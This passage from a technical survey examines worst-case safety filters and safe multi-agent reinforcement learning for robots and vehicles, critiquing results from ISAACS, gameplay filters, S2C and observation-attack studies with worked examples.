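For a small system, a computer can solve the recursion on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. ISAACS replaces the grid with three neural networks: a safety policy, an adversary, and a critic that estimates the safety value of each state and pair of actions.

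In each episode, the algorithm picks a starting state and an adversary, and the safety policy tries to avoid failure. The algorithm then updates the critic to fit the recursion, the adversary to lower the critic's estimate, and the safety policy to raise it. It updates the safety policy less often than the adversary, so that the adversary has time to adapt. This imitates the order of moves in the recursion.

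A safety policy trained against only the latest adversary could forget how to handle earlier ones. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of past safety policies and adversaries, plays them against each other and drops the weakest. Adversaries that cause more failures appear more often in later episodes.

For training, Hsu and colleagues use a discounted recursion:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{g(x),\, V(x')\}\big].$$

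The first term gives safe states with a larger margin a higher value, which Li and Azizan's definition doesn't do. But it also makes the value too high when danger is distant. Suppose the margin is 1 now and for the next six steps, and then falls to −1 whatever the agent does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $1 - 2 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.04$, so the state wrongly counts as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this error occurs only when failure is at least 69 steps away, and it disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

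*MAGICS* (2024) changes training so that each network's update accounts for how the others will respond. The paper proves that training converges, but only locally. At that point, the adversary can't do more damage by changing its policy slightly, although a very different attack might still succeed. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the same approach inside a learned simulator, where the adversary alters the predicted next state. The method ends a simulated episode early when it reaches states the training data don't support, because predictions there are unreliable.

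### Why survival proves so little

Safety requires one policy that works against every opponent. One successful attack shows that a policy fails this requirement, but a policy that survives many attacks may still fail against an untested one. A filter that checks actions by simulating a learned safety policy against a learned adversary is too cautious if the safety policy is weak, and approves dangerous actions if the adversary is weak.

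Hsu and colleagues measured this on a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to compute the exact solution. Their safety policy failed against the true worst-case opponent when started from 10.4 per cent of the states in which safety was possible. For 12 per cent of the states from which it failed, a simulation against the learned adversary wrongly predicted safety.

They therefore propose a filter that doesn't rely on the learned adversary. It simulates the safety policy without disturbance to get a planned path, then calculates every state the car could reach under any permitted disturbance while a simple controller steers it back towards that path. The filter approves the driver's proposed action only if all of these states are safe. In tests from 395 states in which the safety policy was known to survive, the filter kept the car safe every time with a horizon of 50 steps.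 Simulation against the learned adversary kept it safe in 99 per cent of tests, and a filter that checks only whether the critic's estimate is positive did so in 94 per cent.

The theorem behind this filter guarantees safety only for the horizon plus one step. A longer guarantee requires the car to reach a region where a known controller can keep it safe for ever. The theorem also requires a bound on the error from treating the car's motion as linear along the path. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues instead enlarged the permitted disturbances by 5 per cent, so the theorem covers the tests only if that increase was enough to account for the error.

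Checking every disturbance is hard for complicated robots, so *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) returns to simulation against the learned adversary. It uses four-legged robots with 36 state variables. Before approving an action, the filter simulates taking it and then following the safety policy while the adversary attacks. It approves the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling.

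The training covered forces of up to 50 newtons on the robot's body. When people tugged at a real robot, it completed 7 of 10 runs with the filter and none without it. It withstood 33 of the 35 tugs that were no more than about 10 per cent above the 50-newton limit, so it sometimes fell under forces close to those in training. On rough ground, which the training didn't include, it stayed upright in 10 of 10 runs with the filter and 5 of 10 without it.

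Nguyen and colleagues also trained new adversaries in simulation, each to defeat one method. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 runs that ended without a fall. The critic filter relies on the critic's estimate instead of a simulation.

| Method in control | Random disturbances | Adversary trained against the safety policy | Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | Adversary trained against the critic filter |
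|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy alone | 88 | 37 | 17 | 44 |
| Gameplay filter | 84 | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Critic filter | 86 | 37 | 10 | 44 |

Tests with random disturbances missed most of the weaknesses. Even an adversary trained to defeat a particular filter can be far from the worst case for it. The critic filter survived 44 per cent of runs against its own adversary, but only 10 per cent against the one trained to beat the gameplay filter. The low survival rates may partly reflect starting states from which no policy could have survived, which can't be identified because nobody can compute the true safe set of such a robot. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on their filter alone where failure would be catastrophic.

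### Playing to win behind a safety filter

A competing robot needs both kinds of safety. It must avoid harm, and it must not be easy to beat. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues try to achieve these one after the other. In their main task, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and the first to reach the opponent's line wins. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot closing in faster is at fault. Exactly one robot is at fault for each violation, so the game stays zero-sum.

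Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), has two training stages:

1. Each robot gets a safety filter, which knows nothing about the aim of the game. MAGICS trains a safety policy, an adversary and a critic. The filter approves a proposed action if the critic rates it safe against the worst-case reply. Otherwise it searches for a similar action that the critic rates safe, and if it finds none, the safety policy takes over.
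2. The robots learn to win with their filters switched on. The simulator carries out the filtered actions, so a robot that keeps proposing dangerous moves finds out what happens when the filter changes them. In a share of the matches, the opponent is an earlier version of one of the policies, which stops the robots from specialising against one style of play.

The second stage is decentralised training, since each robot runs its own copy of PPO without a central critic. Both robots keep their filters when they compete.

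### What the theorem covers

Let $\Omega_i$ be the set of states from which robot $i$ can stay safe whatever its opponent does. An action is safe if it keeps the robot in $\Omega_i$ for every opponent action. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

Wu and colleagues measure how easy a policy is to beat by its exploitability, the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against its worst-case opponent. A policy is $\varepsilon$-safe in McCracken and Bowling's sense when its exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$. By the theorem, if two robots with perfect filters start in safe states and play a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another policy that uses only safe actions. If a robot had a better safe policy, it could have used that policy in the filtered game too, because the filter wouldn't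 have changed any of its actions. The original policies would then not have been an equilibrium.

Perfect filters protect a robot from harm whatever its opponent does, but the payoff guarantee covers only opponents that also restrict themselves to safe actions. In the crossing example, suppose each vehicle's score is its own number of crossings minus the other's. Perfect filters let both vehicles only wait, so both score 0, and no safe policy does better. If vehicle 2 removes its filter and always goes, it gains a point on every trip and vehicle 1 loses one, though they never crash because vehicle 1 is always waiting.

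The theorem also takes an equilibrium as given, and the training in the second stage may not find one.

### How the robots performed

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that learn to win and to be safe at the same time. One ends the episode at a violation, one subtracts a penalty from the reward, and two limit the expected cost: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), on which MACPO builds, and a Lagrangian version of PPO. They also tested each baseline with S2C's filter added after training, for the matches only. In the second game in the table, an attacker must reach a line before time runs out and a defender must stop it. All figures are percentages averaged over five training runs. In each pair, the first number is without the filter and the second is with it.

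| Method | First game: wins | First game: episodes without a violation | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0 / 51.3 | 84.2 / 87.6 | 68.1 / 46.0 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 / 53.5 | 75.9 / 89.2 | 51.4 / 41.6 | 68.9 / 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 / 40.5 | 65.3 / 84.3 | 22.3 / 30.6 | 46.9 / 71.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 / 44.6 | 69.1 / 91.5 | 63.0 / 49.5 | 67.6 / 75.7 |
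| S2C, filter in training and matches | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

S2C won most often in both games. The filtered baselines are the most informative comparison, because they used the same filter in the matches but had trained without it. In the first game, the best of them won 53.5 per cent of its matches. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots hadn't learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to change. In the attack and defence game, adding the filter cut the early-termination method's win rate by 22 percentage points without making the method any safer.

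An agent that commits a violation loses the match at once, so some of S2C's wins must have come from opponents that fell or caused a collision. The win rates don't separate these wins from wins by reaching the line.

In the first game, the strongest opponent in the pool beat S2C by a net 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points against the baselines. The pool included robots without filters, so S2C did reasonably well even against opponents the theorem doesn't cover. But the 11 points are only a lower bound on S2C's exploitability, because no opponent in the pool was trained specifically to beat it. Such an opponent could do much better, as the specially trained adversaries did against the gameplay filter.

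Wu and colleagues also had real robots play the attack and defence game against a person, with ten trials per role and method. They tested the baselines without filters.

| Method | Robot attacks: touchdowns / trials without a violation | Robot defends: attacks stopped / trials without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 / 8 | 7 / 9 |
| Early termination | 5 / 6 | 6 / 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 / 3 | 4 / 5 |
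| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 / 2 | 1 / 6 |
| CPO | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 |

The person reached higher peak speeds against S2C than against any other method, so S2C's results don't seem to come from easier opposition. But each method had ten trials, so S2C's lead over early termination could be due to chance. Physical safety can be a poor indicator of payoff. The CPO defender never committed a violation because it wandered across the field without challenging the attacker, and it lost every time.

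### What changes when the filter is imperfect

A perfect filter would prevent every violation under any task policy, provided the robot started in a safe state. In the attack and defence game, the same learned filter allowed violations in 12 per cent of episodes with S2C's policy and in 31 per cent with the early-termination policy. The robot's safety therefore depends on the task policy as well as the filter, although the aim was to separate the two.

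A filter can mistakenly approve an unsafe action, in which case the robot may fall or collide, or block a safe action that the robot could have used to win. Each error breaks a different part of the theorem. Suppose the filter wrongly forbids a sharp left turn. The robots may reach an equilibrium of the filtered game in which neither makes that turn, but an opponent with a better filter could make it and win safely. The proof then fails because the original filter would change the actions of a robot that tried the better policy.

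In the small car task that Hsu and colleagues could solve exactly, their critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 per cent. The S2C filter also uses a barrier condition, which rules out some safe actions even when the critic is exact.

Wu and colleagues leave open how far the policies can be from an equilibrium when the filter has errors of a given size. A bound would probably need more than an average error rate, because an opponent can steer play towards states where the filter is wrong.

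### Is worst-case safety too cautious?

Critics say worst-case methods give up too much performance to prevent events that rarely happen. Some of this caution comes from approximations rather than from the worst-case requirement. Yun and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of computing large safe sets, which leaves designers with small ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that the ISAACS filter that checks every disturbance intervened about five times as often as an exact filter would have. Better computation can reduce this caution without weakening the guarantee.

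Even so, a filter can slow a robot considerably. On rough ground, Nguyen and colleagues' robot took 41 seconds on average to reach its goal with the gameplay filter, compared with 16 seconds in the runs it completed without one. It completed twice as many runs with the filter, so whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how harmful a fall would be.

Nguyen and colleagues reply directly to this criticism, arguing that "worst case" means the worst case within a set that the designer chooses. For example, engineers certify a lift for every load up to 300 kilograms, rather than for 95 per cent of those loads or for every conceivable load. A worst-case guarantee over a narrow set can be less cautious than a probabilistic guarantee over a broad one.

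This is a good answer for wind, friction and tugs, which have natural limits that engineers can measure. It is less convincing for other agents. At the crossing, the opponent has only two actions, and vehicle 1 can never go unless the designer leaves "go" out of the opponent's set. The guarantee then depends on the other driver keeping a promise, like the contracts between shielded teammates, but a rival may have a reason to break it.

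It is safer to rely on limits to what an opponent can physically do than on limits to what it will choose to do. In the pursuit, the required gap of four cells follows from the pursuer's top speed, whatever the pursuer intends. The designer still has to get that speed right. If the pursuer can gain two cells a step, the agent needs a gap of seven, and an agent that starts with four is caught after two steps.

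## What remains of a team's safety when a teammate goes wrong?

A team's cost depends on every agent's policy, so a cost guarantee for a jointly trained team covers only the team's joint policy at the end of training.

Suppose many pairs of vehicles train for the crossing with a limit of 0.1 on the collision probability. In some pairs, one vehicle learns to always go and the other to go 10 per cent of the time. In other pairs, each goes 32 per cent of the time. Every pair meets the limit. The table shows the collision probability when one vehicle keeps its policy and its partner changes.

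| Vehicle that keeps its policy | Original partner | Partner from a pair with the roles reversed | Partner that always goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has priority, always goes | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives way, goes 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Equal split, goes 32% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The vehicle that gives way stays within the limit with any partner because its own policy is enough to keep it there, but the vehicle with priority is safe only because its partner waits. The two vehicles shared the same cost during training, so the team's cost alone doesn't show which agents depend on their partners.

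### A fault, a stranger or an enemy

A teammate $j$ with a faulty sensor receives the observation $o_j + \delta$ instead of $o_j$. Its policy is unchanged, and the error $\delta$ isn't meant to cause harm. An unfamiliar teammate observes correctly and shares the team's goal, but follows a different policy, perhaps because another company trained it. A hostile teammate picks its actions to raise the team's cost, so the others face the worst-case game of the previous section.

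The case of an attacker who controls a teammate's sensor combines the first and last cases, because the attacker chooses $\delta$ to do harm but can act only through the teammate's own policy.

### Attacks on what the agents observe

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests teams against this kind of attacker. The attack happens after training, when the policies are fixed. The attacker knows the full state and has access to the agents' policies and critics. It can alter the observations of only a few randomly chosen agents, and it can change each number in an observation by at most $\epsilon$. It tries to raise the team's total safety cost without lowering the reward, so that an operator who monitors only the reward won't notice.

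The attacker therefore knows a lot but can change little. Access to the critics is a strong assumption, because agents don't need them after training. The study suggests that an attacker could train substitute critics from recorded behaviour, but doesn't test this.

The study attacks MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two newer methods, HASAC-Lag and WCMASAC. HASAC-Lag penalises expected cost, while WCMASAC penalises the average cost of the worst outcomes. The most detailed results come from a task in which six agents control two simulated robot hands that turn objects. The team incurs a cost of 1 each step that one particular finger moves outside its permitted range. The table gives average reward and cost per episode with three of the six agents affected and $\epsilon = 0.06$. For the deliberate attack, it shows whichever of the study's two versions caused the higher cost.

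| Method | No disturbance: reward / cost | Random noise: reward / cost | Deliberate attack: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66.1 | 497 / 128.8 | 538 / 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 619 / 0.0 | 597 / 0.0 | 627 / 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7.2 | 610 / 8.1 | 635 / 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 26.9 | 502 / 46.9 | 586 / 50.1 |

The deliberate attack raised the cost by between 19 and 64 per episode. The average reward rose slightly in every case, so an operator who watched only the reward would have had no warning.

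The random noise can stand for a faulty sensor. It nearly doubled MACPO's cost, almost as large an increase as the deliberate attack caused, and raised HASAC-Lag's by about three quarters. It had little or no effect on the cost of the other two methods. Noise also lowered the reward by 3 to 8 per cent, but this was less than the normal variation between episodes or runs, so an operator might take a while to notice.

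The study doesn't state the cost limits used in training, so we can tell how much the cost rose but not whether a team crossed its limit. The cost in this task also depends on a single finger, which makes it a weaker test of how harm spreads between teammates than a collision cost would be. In a second task, where the six-agent HalfCheetah robot had to keep away from a moving obstacle, deliberate attacks on more agents led to higher costs for all four methods. The third task, an intersection without traffic lights, is closest to the crossing, but the study used it mainly to compare versions of its own attack on WCMASAC with one affected vehicle.

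The study also argues that safety constraints make agents more predictable, and so easier to attack. This is plausible, but testing it would require attacking teams trained without constraints, and the study attacks only safe methods. It proposes but doesn't test two defences: comparing the predicted cost with the observed cost during operation, and training agents with disturbed observations.

### What the upper bound means

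The study proves a limit on how much the expected cost can rise when the observations of $m$ agents are disturbed for one step:

$$\tilde V_c(s) - V_c(s) \;\le\; 2m^2\,\epsilon\,L_{\max}\,c_{\text{ind}}\Big(p_{\text{unsafe}}(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $L_{\max}$ measures how sharply an agent's action probabilities can change with its observation. The constant $c_{\text{ind}}$ sets the scale of one agent's influence on cost, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ is the highest probability, over all joint actions, of reaching an unsafe state. The product of $c_{\text{ind}}$ and the bracket, called $B$ below, limits how much a change in one agent's action can alter the expected cost.

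The bound is linear in $\epsilon$ because a disturbance twice as large can shift an agent's action probabilities twice as far. The factor $m^2$ is the product of two worst cases. The joint action probabilities of $m$ agents can shift up to $m$ times as much as those of one agent, and a change in all $m$ actions can alter the expected cost up to $m$ times as much as a change in one.

But this counts the number of agents twice. The agents draw their actions independently, so the proof could change their policies one at a time. Under the same assumptions, each change would add at most $\epsilon L_{\max} B$ to the expected cost, so the total increase would be at most $m\,\epsilon L_{\max} B$, which grows only linearly with $m$.

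Suppose $\epsilon L_{\max} = 0.05$ and $B = 1$. A disturbance can then shift at most 5 per cent of an agent's action probability. For one, two and three affected agents, the study's bound is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, while the linear bound is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. If the cost is the number of agents that take a wrong action, the linear bound is exact.

The study concludes from the squared number of affected agents that affecting more agents could be worse than disturbing each one more strongly. In its experiments, the number of agents often mattered more than $\epsilon$, but the rise in cost was far from quadratic. In the robot-hand task, going from one affected agent to three under the attack aimed at cost multiplied the rise in cost by between 1.6 and 3.2, depending on the method. Quadratic growth would have multiplied it by 9.

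An upper bound also doesn't show that any harm occurs, because the actual rise can be zero. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, random noise in three agents left the cost at zero, which is consistent with the bound. Proving that an attack must cause harm would require a lower bound above the undisturbed cost, but the study's lower bound on the cost of an attacked episode is zero.

The bound may also be too loose to be reassuring. For a whole episode, it has an extra term that grows with $m^3\epsilon^2$. With three affected agents, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon L_{\max} = 0.05$, $c_{\text{ind}} = 1$ and a possible move into an unsafe state, it allows the cost to rise by about 276,000. The linear argument reduces this to 1,500. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100, so neither figure rules out any possible increase.

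### Can an agent prepare for strangers?

Agents trained together adapt to one another. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must instead collaborate with teammates it has never encountered, who share its overall objective.

Part of the difficulty is that separately trained agents can settle on different conventions when several are equally good, such as which vehicle has priority. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) therefore looks for strategies that still work if the partner has settled on a different convention. At the crossing, this would favour the equal split, which still works when partners are swapped but earns a total reward of 0.63, compared with 1.1 for a fixed priority.

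*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes two common ways to prepare agents for unseen partners: using known symmetries of this kind, and training with partners that behave as differently as possible. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that varied partners often aren't enough for reliable cooperation with unseen ones. They got better results by blocking some states during training, which exposed agents to a wider range of poorly performing partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner across a very large number of environments. These agents worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods did.

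These results are about success at a shared task. They don't show that a new team stays within a cost limit, and in the robot-hand experiments cost rose along with reward.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) comes closer to safety. Its method infers a robot's physical limits from how it moved in an earlier joint task, so that a new partner can allow for them when the two carry an object together. The pair coordinated nearly as well as when the partner knew the true limits. However, the method assumes that the observed robot's goals and way of choosing actions are known, that everything is observable, and that the possible limits form a finite list.

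*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that training for unfamiliar teammates with a varied pool of partners also requires a prior, meaning an assumed probability of meeting each kind. A limit on average cost then holds only for that mixture. Suppose 10 per cent of the other vehicles always go and the rest always wait. If the trained vehicle always goes, it stays within a collision limit of 0.1 on average, but it crashes every time it meets another vehicle that always goes. If those vehicles actually make up 30 per cent of the mixture, its collision rate rises to 0.3. To stay within the limit for every mixture, it can go in only 10 per cent of trips, which cuts its average reward from 1 to 0.1.

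### A guarantee from recorded episodes

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee for an agent that can't control its teammates. The method uses recorded episodes of the agent working with those teammates, and a set of candidate policies for the agent. It estimates how well each candidate would have done by giving more weight to episodes in which the agent acted as the candidate would. If the agent braked when it had a 0.5 probability of braking, and a candidate would have braked with probability 0.8, that decision multiplies the episode's weight by 1.6.

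The method then cautiously estimates each candidate's average score on the constraint and rejects candidates that might fall short. It returns the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward, or no policy if none passes. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, the chance of accepting a candidate that fails the constraint is at most 5 per cent.

The guarantee holds only if the teammates follow the same policies as in the recorded data and do not change them in response to the agent's new policy. The teammates are unfamiliar only in that the agent didn't train with them. The guarantee does not cover a teammate that appears after the recording. Zorzi and colleagues also supply a list of policies the teammates might be using, which makes the estimates more precise.

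In a simple coordination game, a baseline that skipped the safety check chose a failing policy in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, while the new method never did. In a two-player version of blackjack, the method needed at least 5,000 recorded episodes before it returned any policies. With very little data, the less strict of its two statistical tests occasionally accepted a failing policy. In a larger food-gathering game, the method returned a policy about 75 per cent of the time when it used the less strict test and 10,000 episodes. The main drawback of the guarantee is therefore that the agent may have no approved policy until it has collected much more data.

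The evidence for physical safety is indirect because none of the tests measured collisions or damage. The constraint in the first two games rewarded agents for choosing the same action, and in the third it set a minimum average reward.

### Filters that allow for bad information

A safety filter can protect against a faulty sensor if designers know how large the sensor's errors can be. For example, the barrier condition for the two robots with 0.8 metres to spare limits their combined closing speed to 0.8 metres per second. If the measured gap can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the filter must assume that only 0.6 metres remain and limit the speed to 0.6 metres per second. The robots lose a quarter of their permitted speed even when the measurement is correct. The guarantee still fails if the error reaches 0.3 metres, because the filter allows for only 0.2.

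*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to vehicles that share the road with human drivers. Each vehicle knows its own state accurately, but its information about the others may be wrong by up to a known amount. The barrier condition must hold for every true state consistent with those errors. A learned policy chooses lanes and speeds, and its training includes an extra critic that estimates the worst return a disturbed observation could cause. In a driving simulator, the method had more collision-free runs and higher returns than the comparison methods. The higher returns under disturbance don't show how much reward is lost to the extra caution when observations are accurate.

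Information can also be out of date. If a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second has its position reported 0.2 seconds late, the report is off by 3 metres. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) measured such delays on one-tenth-scale cars, included them in training and widened the filter's safety margins to allow for them. They report better safety and more stable coordination in simulation and on the real cars. If the filter finds no safe action, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. The guarantee doesn't cover this stop, because the barrier condition can no longer be met, and a vehicle close behind may not be able to stop in time.

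### When the teammate is hostile

Knowing the error sizes helps little against a hostile teammate, which can report a false position far outside the permitted range. A worst-case filter based on the agent's own sensors still works, but the team loses most of what it gained by cooperating.

Teammates can sometimes compensate for an affected agent. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a team is exactly at its cost limit and the unaffected agents can influence the cost, those agents have a response that cancels a small increase in it. The proof does not show that trained agents will choose this response.

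Suppose vehicle 1 always goes at the crossing, and vehicle 2 starts going 12 per cent of the time instead of 10. Vehicle 1 can bring the team back within the limit by going 83 per cent of the time, but only if it detects the change and can still adjust its policy after training.
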